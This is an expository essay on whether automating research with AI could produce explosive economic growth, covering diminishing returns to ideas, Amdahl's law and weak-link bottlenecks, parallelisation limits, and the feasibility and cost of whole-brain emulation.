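The transition cut the link from output to population, but output still pays for research. Rich countries have kept the number of researchers growing by educating more people and moving a larger share of them into research. That share must stop rising well before it reaches 100 percent, because other essential work also needs people. More funding can draw workers from other jobs into research, but it does not increase the number of adults. The essayist Alexander (2019), in *1960*, describes the slowdown in population growth as the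 cancellation of a singularity. Industrial machinery partly made up for this slowdown, but it did not turn wealth into researchers as farming once had. Machines that did the research themselves could restore that link. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes it in its model as an economic feedback loop, in which higher output finances further research.

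### Whether the old acceleration was real

Economic output could in principle have kept accelerating after population stopped doing so. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman built a statistical model of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces, from 10,000 BC to the present. Unlike von Foerster's smooth curve, the model includes random shocks, such as plagues or wars, that can knock the economy off course. Roodman also used the data to estimate whether a larger economy grows faster, and found evidence that it does. Most observations fell between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's predictions. When run forward, the model almost always produced an explosion, with 2047 as the median date for infinite output.

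Roodman read the infinity as a sign that the world economy is unstable and might as easily collapse as take off, not as a literal forecast. Growth over the last half century has also been slower than the model predicts.

Ben Garfinkel objected in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that much of the ancient data is little better than guesswork. There are no censuses from 5000 BC, and historians often fill the gaps with assumptions about how population must have grown. Even if the figures are roughly right, they may show a few separate jumps, such as the spread of farming and the Industrial Revolution, with fairly steady growth in between. Explaining this pattern would not require a continuous loop in which every increase in population speeds up the next.

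Kremer had anticipated part of this. He argued that errors in the early figures matter less than they seem, because growth was so slow that even a large proportional error is tiny in absolute terms. He also thought the historians behind his main source had imagined population levelling off between great inventions, which would bias the data against his model.

Kremer's own figures nevertheless give Garfinkel some support. Population tripled from 50 million in 1000 BC to 150 million in 200 BC, growing by about 0.14 percent a year. Between AD 1 and 1600 the population was always larger than that, yet it grew about half as fast on average. The Black Death and the Mongol conquests account for some of the difference, and he argues that such disasters average out over long enough periods. But even over a period as long as sixteen centuries, a larger population did not produce faster growth.

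Comparing isolated regions gives better evidence that population size matters, because it does not require growth rates for every century. The evidence that growth followed a smooth curve toward a singularity is weaker. Whichever account of the distant past is right, there is no sign of the earlier acceleration in the last sixty years.

### More researchers for the same growth

Once population growth slowed, economists could see how much effort it took to keep technology advancing at a steady percentage rate. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) measured research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the number of researchers working on it. They estimated that number by dividing research spending by the wage of highly educated workers. If research productivity were constant, a team of fixed size could keep a technology growing at the same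 percentage rate forever.

Bloom and colleagues' best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Keeping that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat have risen fairly steadily since the 1960s, but research on them has grown severalfold. They also found that research productivity had declined in medicine and within individual companies. In the US economy as a whole, research effort has risen about 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has slowed. Research productivity across the economy fell by about 5 percent a year, halving roughly every 14 years.

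Jones's research equation can be used to convert these declines into values of β, the strength of diminishing returns. Assuming no parallelisation penalty, Bloom and colleagues' estimates of β are 3.1 for the whole economy and 0.2 for chips. Each time technology doubles, holding growth steady requires 2^β times as many researchers, or about 8.6 times as many for the whole economy and about 1.15 times as many for chips.

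The number of researchers needed grew slightly faster for chips, the standard example of ideas getting harder to find, than for the whole economy, at about 7 percent a year compared with about 5 percent. Chips look far more favourable when the increase is measured per doubling, because their density doubles much more often than the economy's productivity. The density of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times between the early 1970s and the mid-2010s, and a 15 percent increase with each doubling multiplied the number of researchers needed by roughly 18. Productivity in the whole economy takes about four decades to double once.

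Whether growth runs away when technology supplies its own researchers, however, depends on the return on each doubling. The returns to research, r, are 1/β here, or about 0.3 for the economy and 5 for chips. Growth would not run away at 0.3 even if technology supplied every researcher. At 5, it would run away if technology supplied more than a fifth of research labour, in the sense of s used earlier, provided that doubling chip density also doubled the number of researchers those chips could run. Predictions of an explosion therefore depend heavily on which technology someone takes as typical.

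The estimates also depend on who counts as a researcher. Kremer treated everyone as a potential inventor. He assumed that population grows by 1 percent a year in the countries that do most research and that technology grows by 2 percent, and arrived at a β of 0.6 and an r of 2. His estimate implies the opposite of a parallelisation penalty, since people in a larger population could specialise more and learn from more neighbours. Bloom and colleagues counted only research effort, which has grown much faster than population. If much of that growth came from giving new job titles to people who were already inventing things on farms and in workshops, the true β is lower than 3.1.

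### Arguments over the decline

The OECD describes a dispute over whether constant percentage growth is a fair test. A crop scientist who adds two bushels an acre every year makes the same absolute contribution each time, but the percentage gain shrinks as yields rise, so by the percentage test that scientist's ideas are getting harder to find.

The strength of this objection depends on β. It works well for chips, where β is well below 1 and a fixed team would add more transistors each year than the year before. For the whole economy, β is 3.1, so when technology doubles, the same team adds less than a quarter as much each year as before. By that estimate, ideas have become harder to find whether progress is measured in absolute or proportional terms. Even steady absolute gains would not be enough for a singularity.

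A newer paper, *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026), challenges how Bloom and colleagues linked research to growth. They never observed ideas directly but inferred a shortage of them from slow growth, which assumes that ideas always raise output by the same amount. Fort and colleagues linked patents to census records covering US private employers from 1977 to 2021. As in the earlier work, they found that spending on research and development had tripled while the growth of sales per worker stayed roughly flat.

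Patents per dollar of research, however, rose between 1977 and 2017, and so did patents weighted by how often later ones cited them. At the start of the period, a company that doubled its research spending obtained about 20 percent more patents. At the end, it obtained about 40 percent more. Patents did fall relative to research spending among publicly listed companies, which earlier studies had often relied on. But those companies' share of all patents had dropped from 63 to 55 percent, so a sample limited to them misses much of the new activity.

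Fort and colleagues tested whether patent counts had risen only because companies had begun to protect smaller ideas. They compared each company's patents with its growth and found that the connection had not weakened. Growth from other sources fell, especially after 2002. One possible reason they mention is that companies now gain less from each other's inventions.

If this is right, minds are only one of the slow steps, because a larger supply of ideas would still have to pass through markets, regulation and other companies before it raised output. That is a reason not to treat slow economic growth as direct evidence for step 2. It gives little support to the view that the loop is strong, since tripling research spending did not bring faster growth. Many ideas are also never patented, so there could be an undetected shortage of those.

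### Computers and the growth rate

Bloom and colleagues' figures amount to a test of ordinary research tools. A chip designer in 2014 had simulation software, search engines and computers far faster than any in 1971. Engineers also designed each generation of chips on computers that ran on the previous one. It is hard to think of a tighter feedback loop that still relies on human researchers, yet the industry needed 18 times as many of them to keep growing at the same percentage rate.

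Computers may still have helped a great deal. Measured research productivity reflects both better tools, which raise it, and harder problems, which lower it. The estimates show that the second effect was larger, but without computers productivity would presumably have fallen faster. So step 3 is too strong if it means that tools hardly matter. The evidence supports the weaker claim that tools have not improved quickly enough to offset the growing difficulty of research.

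A useful invention can also make an economy richer without making it grow faster for long. Suppose computers make workers 10 percent more productive and take ten years to spread. Growth is about one percentage point higher during those years, then returns to its old rate, although people stay 10 percent better off. To raise the growth rate permanently, computers would also have to make each later invention arrive sooner.

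American history looks more like the temporary case. Fort and colleagues put average US growth at about 2 percent a year over the last 200 years, a period that includes railways, electricity and the internet. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Pro-Productivity Policies for the US Economy*, describe a productivity surge in the late 1990s and early 2000s, when businesses were adopting computers and the internet on a large scale. Output per hour grew roughly twice as fast as before for about a decade, and then its growth slowed again.

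Some of the missing growth may have occurred without being captured in official statistics. National accounts mostly record what people pay for, so they can leave out the value of a free map, a free encyclopaedia or a video call that replaces an expensive flight. They can also miss improvements in quality, such as when a new phone costs the same as last year's but does much more.

This can't be the whole explanation. Statisticians also undercounted the benefits of antibiotics and electric light, and unless the share they miss has grown, computers can't have raised the growth rate unseen. Some of the decline in research productivity also shows up in physical quantities, which do not depend on prices. Fitting more transistors on a chip and growing more corn in a field have both taken more and more researchers.

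## How one human step limits the speed of research

Computers have made some parts of research millions of times faster without doing the same for research as a whole. Suppose a research project takes people 100 days, and machines then do 90 days of that work instantly. People still need ten days for the rest, so the project becomes ten times faster, and it can't get any faster while that part still takes people ten days. If people still need 50 days, the project becomes only twice as fast.

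This is Amdahl's law, after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors do little for a program if part of it must run in sequence. If people do a share h of the work and machines do the rest m times as fast as before, then

speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/m)

| Days of human work, out of 100 | Speed-up if machines do the rest 10 times faster | Speed-up if machines do the rest instantly |
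|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 1 | 9.2 | 100 |
| 0 | 10 | no limit |

If machines do their share of the research only ten times faster, the last day of human work hardly matters, but if they do it instantly, that day is all the time the research takes. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Karnofsky called this the weakest point in his essays on how AI could transform the world, because automating 99 percent of research might have far less effect than automating all of it.

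### When tasks can replace each other

Amdahl's law assumes that the project needs every step. Economists use a more general measure, the elasticity of substitution, which is how easily one input can replace another. Gas and electric heaters are good substitutes, so a household with unlimited electricity can do without gas. A car needs both an engine and wheels, so a factory with unlimited engines but only four wheels can make only one car. Formally, the elasticity is the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1 percent. It is high for gas and electric heaters and zero for engines and wheels.

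An unlimited supply of one input can raise output without limit only if the elasticity of substitution is at least 1. Below that, the other inputs keep output finite. Suppose two equally important tasks each start with an output of 1, and one then improves without limit. If total output is their ordinary average, it also rises without limit. If it is their harmonic mean, which gives more weight to the smaller number, it never exceeds 2. The harmonic mean corresponds to an elasticity of 0.5 and is the average used in Amdahl's law.

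Economists call tasks with an elasticity below 1 "weak links". Charles Jones's favourite example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 because a rubber seal failed, even though almost everything else worked. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) also quotes his remark that a desk computer is about 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive.

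### Research as a set of tasks

Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones (whose research equation appears above) applied this idea to research in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). In their model, new ideas come from a range of tasks, each done by either people or machines, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1. They considered this the natural case, partly because with a higher elasticity, accumulating machines would make growth explode even if no more tasks were automated.

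What happens to growth depends on how automation proceeds:

- If machines take over some research tasks and automation then stops, technology gets a boost, but its long-run growth rate does not change. The people doing the remaining tasks become the scarce input.
- If machines take over a constant percentage of the remaining tasks each year, a fixed number of researchers can sustain exponential growth. The same people concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, so the labour available for each one keeps rising.
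- If machines take over every task, growth is singular as long as β, the strength of diminishing returns, is below 1.

Whether a singularity can occur depends as much on the elasticity of substitution between tasks as on the share of tasks automated. Aghion and colleagues found that it can occur with only half of all tasks automated if the elasticity is exactly 1.

They also describe how a human step could slow research by becoming less profitable to fund. Suppose every invention needs a machine step followed by a human step, and each new invention displaces the last one from the market. As machines get faster, rivals displace each invention sooner, so companies earn less from paying people to do the human step. In the extreme case, companies stop paying for that step, and growth tapers off.

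Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, estimated the limits for a laboratory with a fixed budget. About two thirds of research spending goes on people and one third on everything else. At an elasticity of 0.5, progress would be 2.25 times as fast if everything else became infinitely productive. Amdahl's law accounts for a factor of 1.5, because a third of the delay disappears. The laboratory can also spend the savings on hiring more people, which buys 1.5 times as much human work, and 1.5 × 1.5 is 2.25. If AI could do only half of the non-human work, because the rest depends on things like telescopes and buildings, progress would be 1.44 times as fast.

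The gains are much larger if machines take over human tasks. If infinitely good machines also did a quarter of what researchers do now, progress would be four times as fast. If they did half, it would be nine times as fast, and if they did 90 percent, 225 times. A large acceleration therefore depends more on the range of tasks machines can do than on how well they do them. Benjamin Jones expects the effects to vary by field. Very intelligent machines might speed up progress enormously in pure mathematics or software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, but they would do less for drug development.

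The elasticity of 0.5 comes from an earlier study that he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor. They found elasticities below 1 in every one of hundreds of scientific and technical fields, and about 0.5 in the median field. But they studied how different people's contributions combine, so the result is only indirect evidence about people and machines. He has more direct evidence from his own work as an economist, where his computer takes a minute to do a statistical calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand. Yet economics has not sped up by anything like that much.

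Bottlenecks can also apply twice, once within a field of research and again in the economy, which needs progress in many fields at once. Even a modest acceleration, though not a singularity, would still make an enormous difference over time. Productivity growth of 1.8 percent a year multiplies living standards by about 15 over 150 years. Growth 1.44 times as fast, or 2.6 percent a year, would multiply them by nearly 50.

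### Weak links in American history

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, looked for weak links in data on US private business from 1950 to 2023 and on several separate industries. They used an elasticity of 0.3, partly because computers' share of national income fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3 percent, even though computing power grew enormously. A falling share is expected when the elasticity is below 1, because the price of an increasingly plentiful input then falls faster than its use rises.

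At this elasticity, infinitely productive software would raise output by less than 1 percent. Even infinite productivity in all the thinking tasks that people could do at a computer, estimated at a third of the economy, would raise output by less than 20 percent.

Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's research tool to identify which tasks machines had taken over, a step they call "heroic". By this measure, the machines' share of tasks rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. If machines had improved just as quickly but still did only the tasks they did in 1950, productivity would have grown 87 percent less since then. People who expect faster growth can also cite this result, because it suggests that most of the growth so far has come from machines taking on new tasks.

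Their model also includes the research loop, in which automation produces ideas and ideas produce more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075. For about 75 years, growth is almost the same whether machines eventually do every task or people always keep 3 percent of them. After that, growth explodes if machines do every task, but falls to about the rate at which people themselves improve if they keep the 3 percent.

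If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, the last human tasks matter much sooner. Income then becomes infinite around 2060 unless some tasks always need people. The March 2026 draft put growth in this scenario at almost 10 percent a year by 2040, and Charles Jones's May slides for a talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), put it at 13 percent. The forecasts are evidently sensitive to the details, but in both versions weak links delay explosive growth without necessarily preventing it.

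### Steps that may stay human

A step may stay human because machines cannot do it well enough or because people will not let them do it. Better machines remove the first reason, but the second may remain however much machines improve, or disappear suddenly when a law changes.

Whether people must choose research problems depends mainly on what machines are able to do. In a paper with the same title as his talk, Charles Jones notes that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people must still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. If a machine reliably picked more fruitful questions, people would probably let it choose. Permission also matters because whoever pays for research usually has a purpose in mind. A cancer charity might not accept a machine's decision to study beetles, even if there were good reasons for it.

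People's ability to judge results also limits the speed of research, most severely where success is hard to measure. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research* describes how Karpathy, an AI researcher, spent months tuning the training of a small language model by hand, then left an AI agent to work on it for one night. The agent found improvements he had missed. Karpathy concluded that researchers should remove themselves from such work where success can be measured objectively, but he found AI worse at anything "softer". Benjamin Jones notes that somebody has to check the work where mistakes have serious consequences, so machines that could reliably check their own work would remove a good deal of human labour.

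Some research can't proceed without official permission. An economist who wants to use confidential US census records needs approval to begin and must go through another official review before releasing the results. Doing the statistics faster shortens neither wait. Karnofsky imagines AI systems that can design and run experiments but cannot get regulatory clearance for them. Part of the delay in approving a drug is the time needed to observe its effects on patients, which is separate from the wait for permission. The rest depends on how many officials there are and what the rules require of them.

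Taking responsibility is also a matter of permission. An engineer who signs off the design of a bridge accepts the consequences if it falls down. A court cannot imprison a program, so the law holds a person or a company responsible. People who will be blamed for a failure usually want to understand what they are signing, and understanding a machine's work can take days. A rule about responsibility can therefore keep people judging results long after machines have become better at it.

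A research step may still need a human because machines can't do it or because they aren't allowed to. Only a lack of ability supports the claim that a singularity needs greater intelligence. A lack of permission is instead a reason to doubt that greater intelligence would be enough to produce one.

### Whether automation can outrun the limit

People rarely leave a slow step as it is. In the 100-day project, the people who used to do the other 90 days of work could help with the last ten. If ten people can share that work, it takes one day, and the project is 100 times faster. The parallelisation penalty usually reduces the gain, and some steps cannot be shared at all. Still, reorganising the work could achieve much more than adding a fast machine to an old routine. Rothschild, Hofman and colleagues argue in *From Augmentation to Reconstruction* (2026) that most organisations still use AI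 to speed up procedures designed before it existed, and that this is the main reason it has not yet been more disruptive.

Inventors can also choose to work on the bottleneck. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that in Jones and Tonetti's model new ideas improve all tasks in a fixed pattern. In reality, automating the slowest task would bring the largest reward. Coey admits that it is much easier to suggest such changes than to build a model that includes them.

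But new tools can also create work for people. Benjamin Jones cites the economist Bronwyn Hall on particle physics, where computers transformed some central tasks but people still do a large share of the important ones, partly because the new tools required new human tasks.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) argues that there will always be weak links but that they will not be human for long. Once robots can do general work as well as a typical person, which the author expects around 2030, the elasticity between human and machine tasks stops mattering. The post forecasts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. Much depends on its assumption that AI's rapid progress on thinking tasks will carry over to physical ones. Karnofsky suggests that it might be enough to fully automate only a few activities, such as making computers, solar panels, and robots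 for mining and manufacturing, even if people still did other work, such as running kindergartens.

Barnett estimates that if the number of remote workers grew a thousandfold, output would rise 300-fold if the elasticity of substitution between remote and other work were 10, but at most threefold if it were 0.5. *Comment on Barnett 2025* objects that the available data cover only much smaller changes. Past data may therefore be a poor guide to a change this large, though the error could go either way. Remote work might replace other work easily at first and then hardly at all, so bottlenecks could tighten as AI spreads.

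According to Davidson and colleagues, bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if tasks are automated fast enough. The model by Aghion, Jones and Jones can be used to estimate how fast that is. With an elasticity of 0.5, a fixed number of researchers and plenty of machines, halving people's share of research tasks has the same effect as quadrupling the number of researchers. Each remaining task gets twice as many people, and there are half as many slow tasks to hold up the rest.

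For growth to accelerate, each doubling of technology must increase this effective number of researchers by more than enough to offset diminishing returns. Estimates by Bloom and colleagues imply that the required increase is about 8.6-fold for the whole economy and 1.15-fold for computer chips. Each doubling would therefore have to cut people's share of the tasks by about two thirds for the whole economy, but by only 7 percent for chips. The true thresholds are probably higher, because the estimates already include the help researchers got from earlier automation.

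Automating the same percentage of the remaining tasks every year would eventually produce a constant growth rate. For growth to keep accelerating, the pace of automation has to keep rising as technology improves, up to and including the tasks that are hardest to automate.

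## More minds, faster minds and better minds

A laboratory with ten chemists could get more done by hiring ninety more, by making the ten think ten times as fast, or by finding one chemist who can solve problems the others can't. A breakthrough in intelligence might bring any of these gains, and each affects the research loop differently. More researchers raise L in Jones's equation, though the parallelisation penalty reduces what they add. Faster researchers also shorten each trip around the loop. Better researchers can do work that ordinary ones could not do in any number or at any speed.

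### Copying people

In *The Most Important Century*, a series of posts on the blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky considers the number of minds alone in a thought experiment. He borrows the Duplicator, a machine from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes*. One adult walks in and two identical adults walk out, with the same memories and skills. Each copy costs something to make and is no cleverer than the original. Copies of Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for the gene-editing tool CRISPR, could run the experiments she has no time for, while other copies retrained in physics or computer science.

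The Duplicator would restore the old loop between people and ideas, because extra output would again pay for extra people. It would also speed up the loop, since copies could start work at once instead of growing up first. Karnofsky thinks the world economy, which now doubles every few decades, could double every year or even every month, until it ran out of something like energy or atoms.

He bases this partly on Roodman's model of economic history, so Garfinkel's doubts about the ancient data apply here too. But figures from Kremer and from Bloom and colleagues allow a rough check that does not depend on ancient history. The check assumes that people copy themselves until income per head falls to the cost of keeping one more person alive, and that a constant share of them do research. If land's share of output is one third, each doubling of technology supports eight times as many people.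 Steady growth needs about 8.6 times as many researchers per doubling, so the loop falls just short of running away. But Kremer thought one third was too high. At one quarter, each doubling supports sixteen times as many people, which is easily enough for the loop to run away.

On these figures, a large supply of ordinary minds could produce runaway growth even though ideas keep getting harder to find, but most of the copies would be poor.

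### How far research can be divided

Unlike a second identical car factory, which doubles the output of cars, a second research team that repeats the first team's work adds almost nothing, because a design only needs to be invented once. Copies of one person would be especially likely to repeat each other's work, because they would tend to have the same ideas.

In Jones's equation, the parallelisation penalty reduces the benefit of extra researchers, but never to zero. At λ = 0.5, a billion times as many researchers would work about 32,000 times as fast and finish ten years of research in under three hours. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) argues that this is implausible. Trammell, an economist at the research organisation Epoch AI, gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No matter how many of today's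 engineers join the team, the factory won't be twice as productive ten minutes later, because they have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

Better tools can raise this limit. For example, an accurate simulator of the production line would let many engineers test changes at the same time. Trammell calls such tools parallelisation technology. In his model, the effective amount of research is either the research effort available or the amount that current tools can put to use in parallel, whichever is smaller.

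Suppose machines take over research and the number of researchers starts to climb. What happens next depends on how quickly parallelisation technology improves:

- If it keeps up with the number of researchers, the usual models are right and the usual condition for an explosion applies.
- If it improves more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, an explosion can still happen, though it takes longer.
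- If it improves only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate indefinitely.

Trammell thinks research has usually been held back by a shortage of researchers more than by the limit on how much extra researchers can speed it up. If so, history offers little evidence of where that limit lies. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed time, to see when additional agents mostly repeat each other's work. AI agents might be far easier to coordinate than people because they can share notes and code without years of training, but he expects this to raise the limit, not remove it.

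Variety matters as well as coordination. Trammell remarks that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr, who disagreed with him about it. A sensible owner of a Duplicator would therefore copy many different people and have copies of the same person study different things.

### Running a mind faster

Speed avoids much of this difficulty. Ten researchers have to divide a problem between them, whereas one researcher who thinks ten times as fast can work through it in order. At λ = 0.5, having ten times as many researchers speeds up progress only about 3.2 times, but making the existing researchers ten times as fast speeds it up ten times, provided they never have to wait for an experiment. In Solomonoff's early model, the singularity came from researchers who kept getting faster.

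Vinge called a very fast human-level mind "weak superhumanity". At a million times normal speed, it would live through more than 2,700 years in a single day. He thought "strong superhumanity" would involve more than speed, and asked whether a greatly sped-up dog's mind would ever understand anything the way a person does, even after living through a thousand years.

Running a dog's mind faster presumably would not give it human insight. Adding more dogs would not help either, since millions of them have lived beside people for thousands of years without learning geometry. The example shows that speed can't replace some abilities, but it is weaker evidence about research, because humans can already do science and have produced a great deal of it in a thousand years. Vinge's point would limit fast human minds only if technology contained problems as far beyond people as geometry is beyond dogs.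 Such problems may exist, but a feedback loop could run away for a long time before reaching them.

### Copying a brain onto a computer

Whole-brain emulation, a computer copy of a particular brain, would be a real Duplicator. Once one emulation was running, its owners could copy its files to make more, and might run them faster than the original. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson imagined an economy populated mostly by copies of a few hundred exceptionally productive people, with wages close to the cost of the hardware and output doubling roughly every month. A typical emulation would still be a human mind, but it would run about a thousand times as fast as a biological one.

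A brain emulation has to produce behaviour in the same way as the brain does. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the diarist's style well, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably invent one. A true emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

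Building a brain emulation involves three jobs, the first of which is scanning, which destroys the brain. Technicians preserve the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph them with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. A newer method uses a gel to swell the tissue until the connections are visible under an ordinary light microscope. The resulting wiring map is called a connectome.

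Modelling turns the connectome, the map of connections between neurons, into a simulation. In a common simple model, each artificial neuron adds up the signals it receives. Their effect gradually fades, and the neuron fires when the total crosses a threshold. The connectome gives the number of connections between two neurons. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) lists the strength and delay of each connection and the electrical properties of each cell among the information it lacks. Researchers have to estimate these, ideally from recordings of a living brain.

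Running the model requires enough memory to hold every connection and enough speed to update them all. For large brains, moving data between chips is now a bigger problem than doing the arithmetic.

### From worms to people

The smallest brains are well mapped but still hard to emulate. In September 2026, Google Research announced the largest complete map so far, of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, in *A connectomics milestone*. The map contains over 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. Work on larger animals is much less advanced, as figures from Zanichelli and colleagues and from Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, show.

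| Animal | Neurons in the brain | Wiring mapped | What simulations include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | about 300, in the whole body | all | basic movement |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | all | feeding, grooming and walking |
| Mouse | 70 million | one cubic millimetre, about 0.2 percent | parts of the brain |
| Human | 86 billion | one cubic millimetre, under a millionth | every neuron, with guessed wiring |

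The human brain simulation, run at Fudan University in 2024, was a test of computing power and did not reproduce any person's mind. It used 14,000 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that also run most AI, and took two minutes to simulate each second of brain activity. The researchers inferred the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show single cells, and gave each neuron between a tenth and a fifth of the connections a real one has.

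Simulations of the fly brain use its real wiring but simplify the neurons. In a 2024 model, every neuron had the same settings, and the strength of each link was its number of connections times a single constant. When the researchers stimulated the taste neurons that detect sugar, the model's activity matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. But Schons notes that most of the virtual brain was silent, so that it wouldn't interfere with feeding. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected a model of a fly's brain to a simulated body, which walked and groomed itself. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) points out that this simulated fly cannot form memories.

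After the release of the male fly connectome, programmers posted videos of virtual flies playing computer games. Mineault concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". Most of the demonstrations whose code he could find did not run a full loop from the senses through the brain to movement, and some relied on a flexible program trained on top of the connectome.

Lifelike movement is weak evidence of a faithful copy. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill (2026) describes a deliberately absurd test that connected the connectome of a roundworm, which has no legs, to a simulated fly's body. After training, an artificial network that translated the worm's signals into leg movements made the body walk like a real fly.

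A better test is whether the activity inside the model also matches the animal's. In *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动*, the Chinese science reporter 许 (2026) describes a fly model from November 2026 that comes closer to passing. Its builders linked 96 leg muscles and thousands of touch sensors to the matching neurons. When they prompted the virtual fly to turn, neurons running down from its brain became active in a pattern similar to that in living flies. Activating those neurons directly also made it turn.

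Memory is a more serious obstacle for a research loop. Brains learn by changing their connections over minutes, days and years, and nobody knows the rules for these changes well enough to copy them. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 forum post, estimates that an emulation with fixed connections might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, which is too short for a research project. An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might gradually begin to resemble someone on a long course of mind-altering drugs.

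### What a copied mind would cost

The same post, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, gives rough estimates, made with an AI model's help, of what running a human emulation would take. At a moderately realistic level of detail, one emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 high-end AI chips, mainly for their memory. Running it on 20,000 chips would cost about $40,000 an hour.

The simulated brain could run at most about five times as fast as a person, far below the speeds Hanson imagined. The simulation has to update every neuron for each tenth of a millisecond of brain time, and all the chips must finish one step before any can start the next. At five times human speed, the chips have 20 microseconds per step. At ten times, they would have only 10, which is too few because the arithmetic alone takes about 11.

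An hour of human-speed thinking would therefore cost between $8,000 and $40,000, or 40 to 200 times as much as an hour of a senior professional's time. By the same estimates, all the AI chips in the world at the end of 2026 could run about 2,000 emulations, compared with the millions of human researchers the world already has. Nobody has built an emulation yet, but if the cost of computing halved every two years, the hourly cost of running one would match a senior professional's wage after about 11 to 15 years.

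Schons thinks a human brain emulation is likely within the next few decades. Mapping the brain's wiring is getting much cheaper. In 2023 a report estimated that a full mouse connectome would cost billions of dollars and take up to 17 years, whereas Schons now expects about $100 million and five years. But mapping is the easiest part of the work to scale. Recording neural activity is much harder, and even in the roundworm, whose wiring scientists first mapped in 1986, the best recordings capture only about half of the neurons at once.

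Copying a brain may also take more computing than a mind needs. The forum post cites an estimate that the brain's useful thinking might need about a thousand times less computing than a detailed biological simulation. AI systems that do research do not copy the brain's biology, so they could avoid the extra computing.

### Minds that can do what others cannot

In many models of research, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives an example of why this is hard to believe. It would mean that some number of first-year computer-science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

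The paper avoids this by dividing AI research into tasks. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing. Both improve as the technology level, A, rises. With the number of human researchers and chips fixed, an explosion requires two kinds of returns to be above 1:

efficiency returns = λη / β

capability returns = λμ / ((1 − σ)β)

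When A rises by 1 percent, efficiency rises by η percent and the share of tasks left to humans falls by μ percent. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is below 1. The smaller of the two returns eventually determines whether growth accelerates.

Efficiency gains work like population growth because they let the same chips run more machine researchers. If efficiency improves fast enough but capability doesn't, machines finish their own tasks quickly, but the work is held up by the tasks people still have to do. In the opposite case, the same computing power is spread over more and more tasks, leaving less for each.

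The paper estimates efficiency returns by comparing two growth rates. AI software becomes about 2.5 times as efficient each year at a fixed task, while the staff of leading laboratories has grown about 2.4-fold a year. The ratio of the logarithms of these rates is 1.07, barely above the threshold. The paper estimates capability returns from METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks that AI can complete. Under its assumptions about how research time divides between long and short tasks, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 percent of the work still left to people. After adjusting for the part of this progress that came from more computing power, the paper estimates capability returns at 3.45.

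Both estimates are very uncertain, ranging from 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and from 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. In 200,000 simulations that varied the inputs, both returns were above 1 in 49 percent of cases. The paper warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. A firmer finding is that efficiency had the lower return in 80 percent of cases, so the number of machine researchers looks like a tighter limit than their ability.

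That finding depends on a narrow meaning of ability. The time a task takes a person is an imperfect guide to how much insight it needs, since a brilliant idea can come in an afternoon. Within each task, the model also treats an outstanding performance as equivalent to an adequate one achieved at a lower cost, so the problem of Radford and the students recurs on a smaller scale. Humans can already do every task in the model, so capability rises as machines catch up with people, and an explosion can happen without machines doing anything that people cannot.

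### Whether ordinary minds are enough

The argument about research requires only what Ord calls a "labour explosion", an increase in the number of researchers without an increase in their intelligence. The increase must be large enough to lift the limit that human minds set on research.

History gives some support to the idea that more minds speed up progress. In Kremer's figures, the population grew from a few million to several billion in about 12,000 years. Human brains changed little over that period, but technology advanced far faster at the end than at the beginning. Copying the best researchers could also raise average ability without raising the maximum. A thousand copies of an excellent chemist would be better than a thousand average chemists, though they might need some other researchers who disagree with them.

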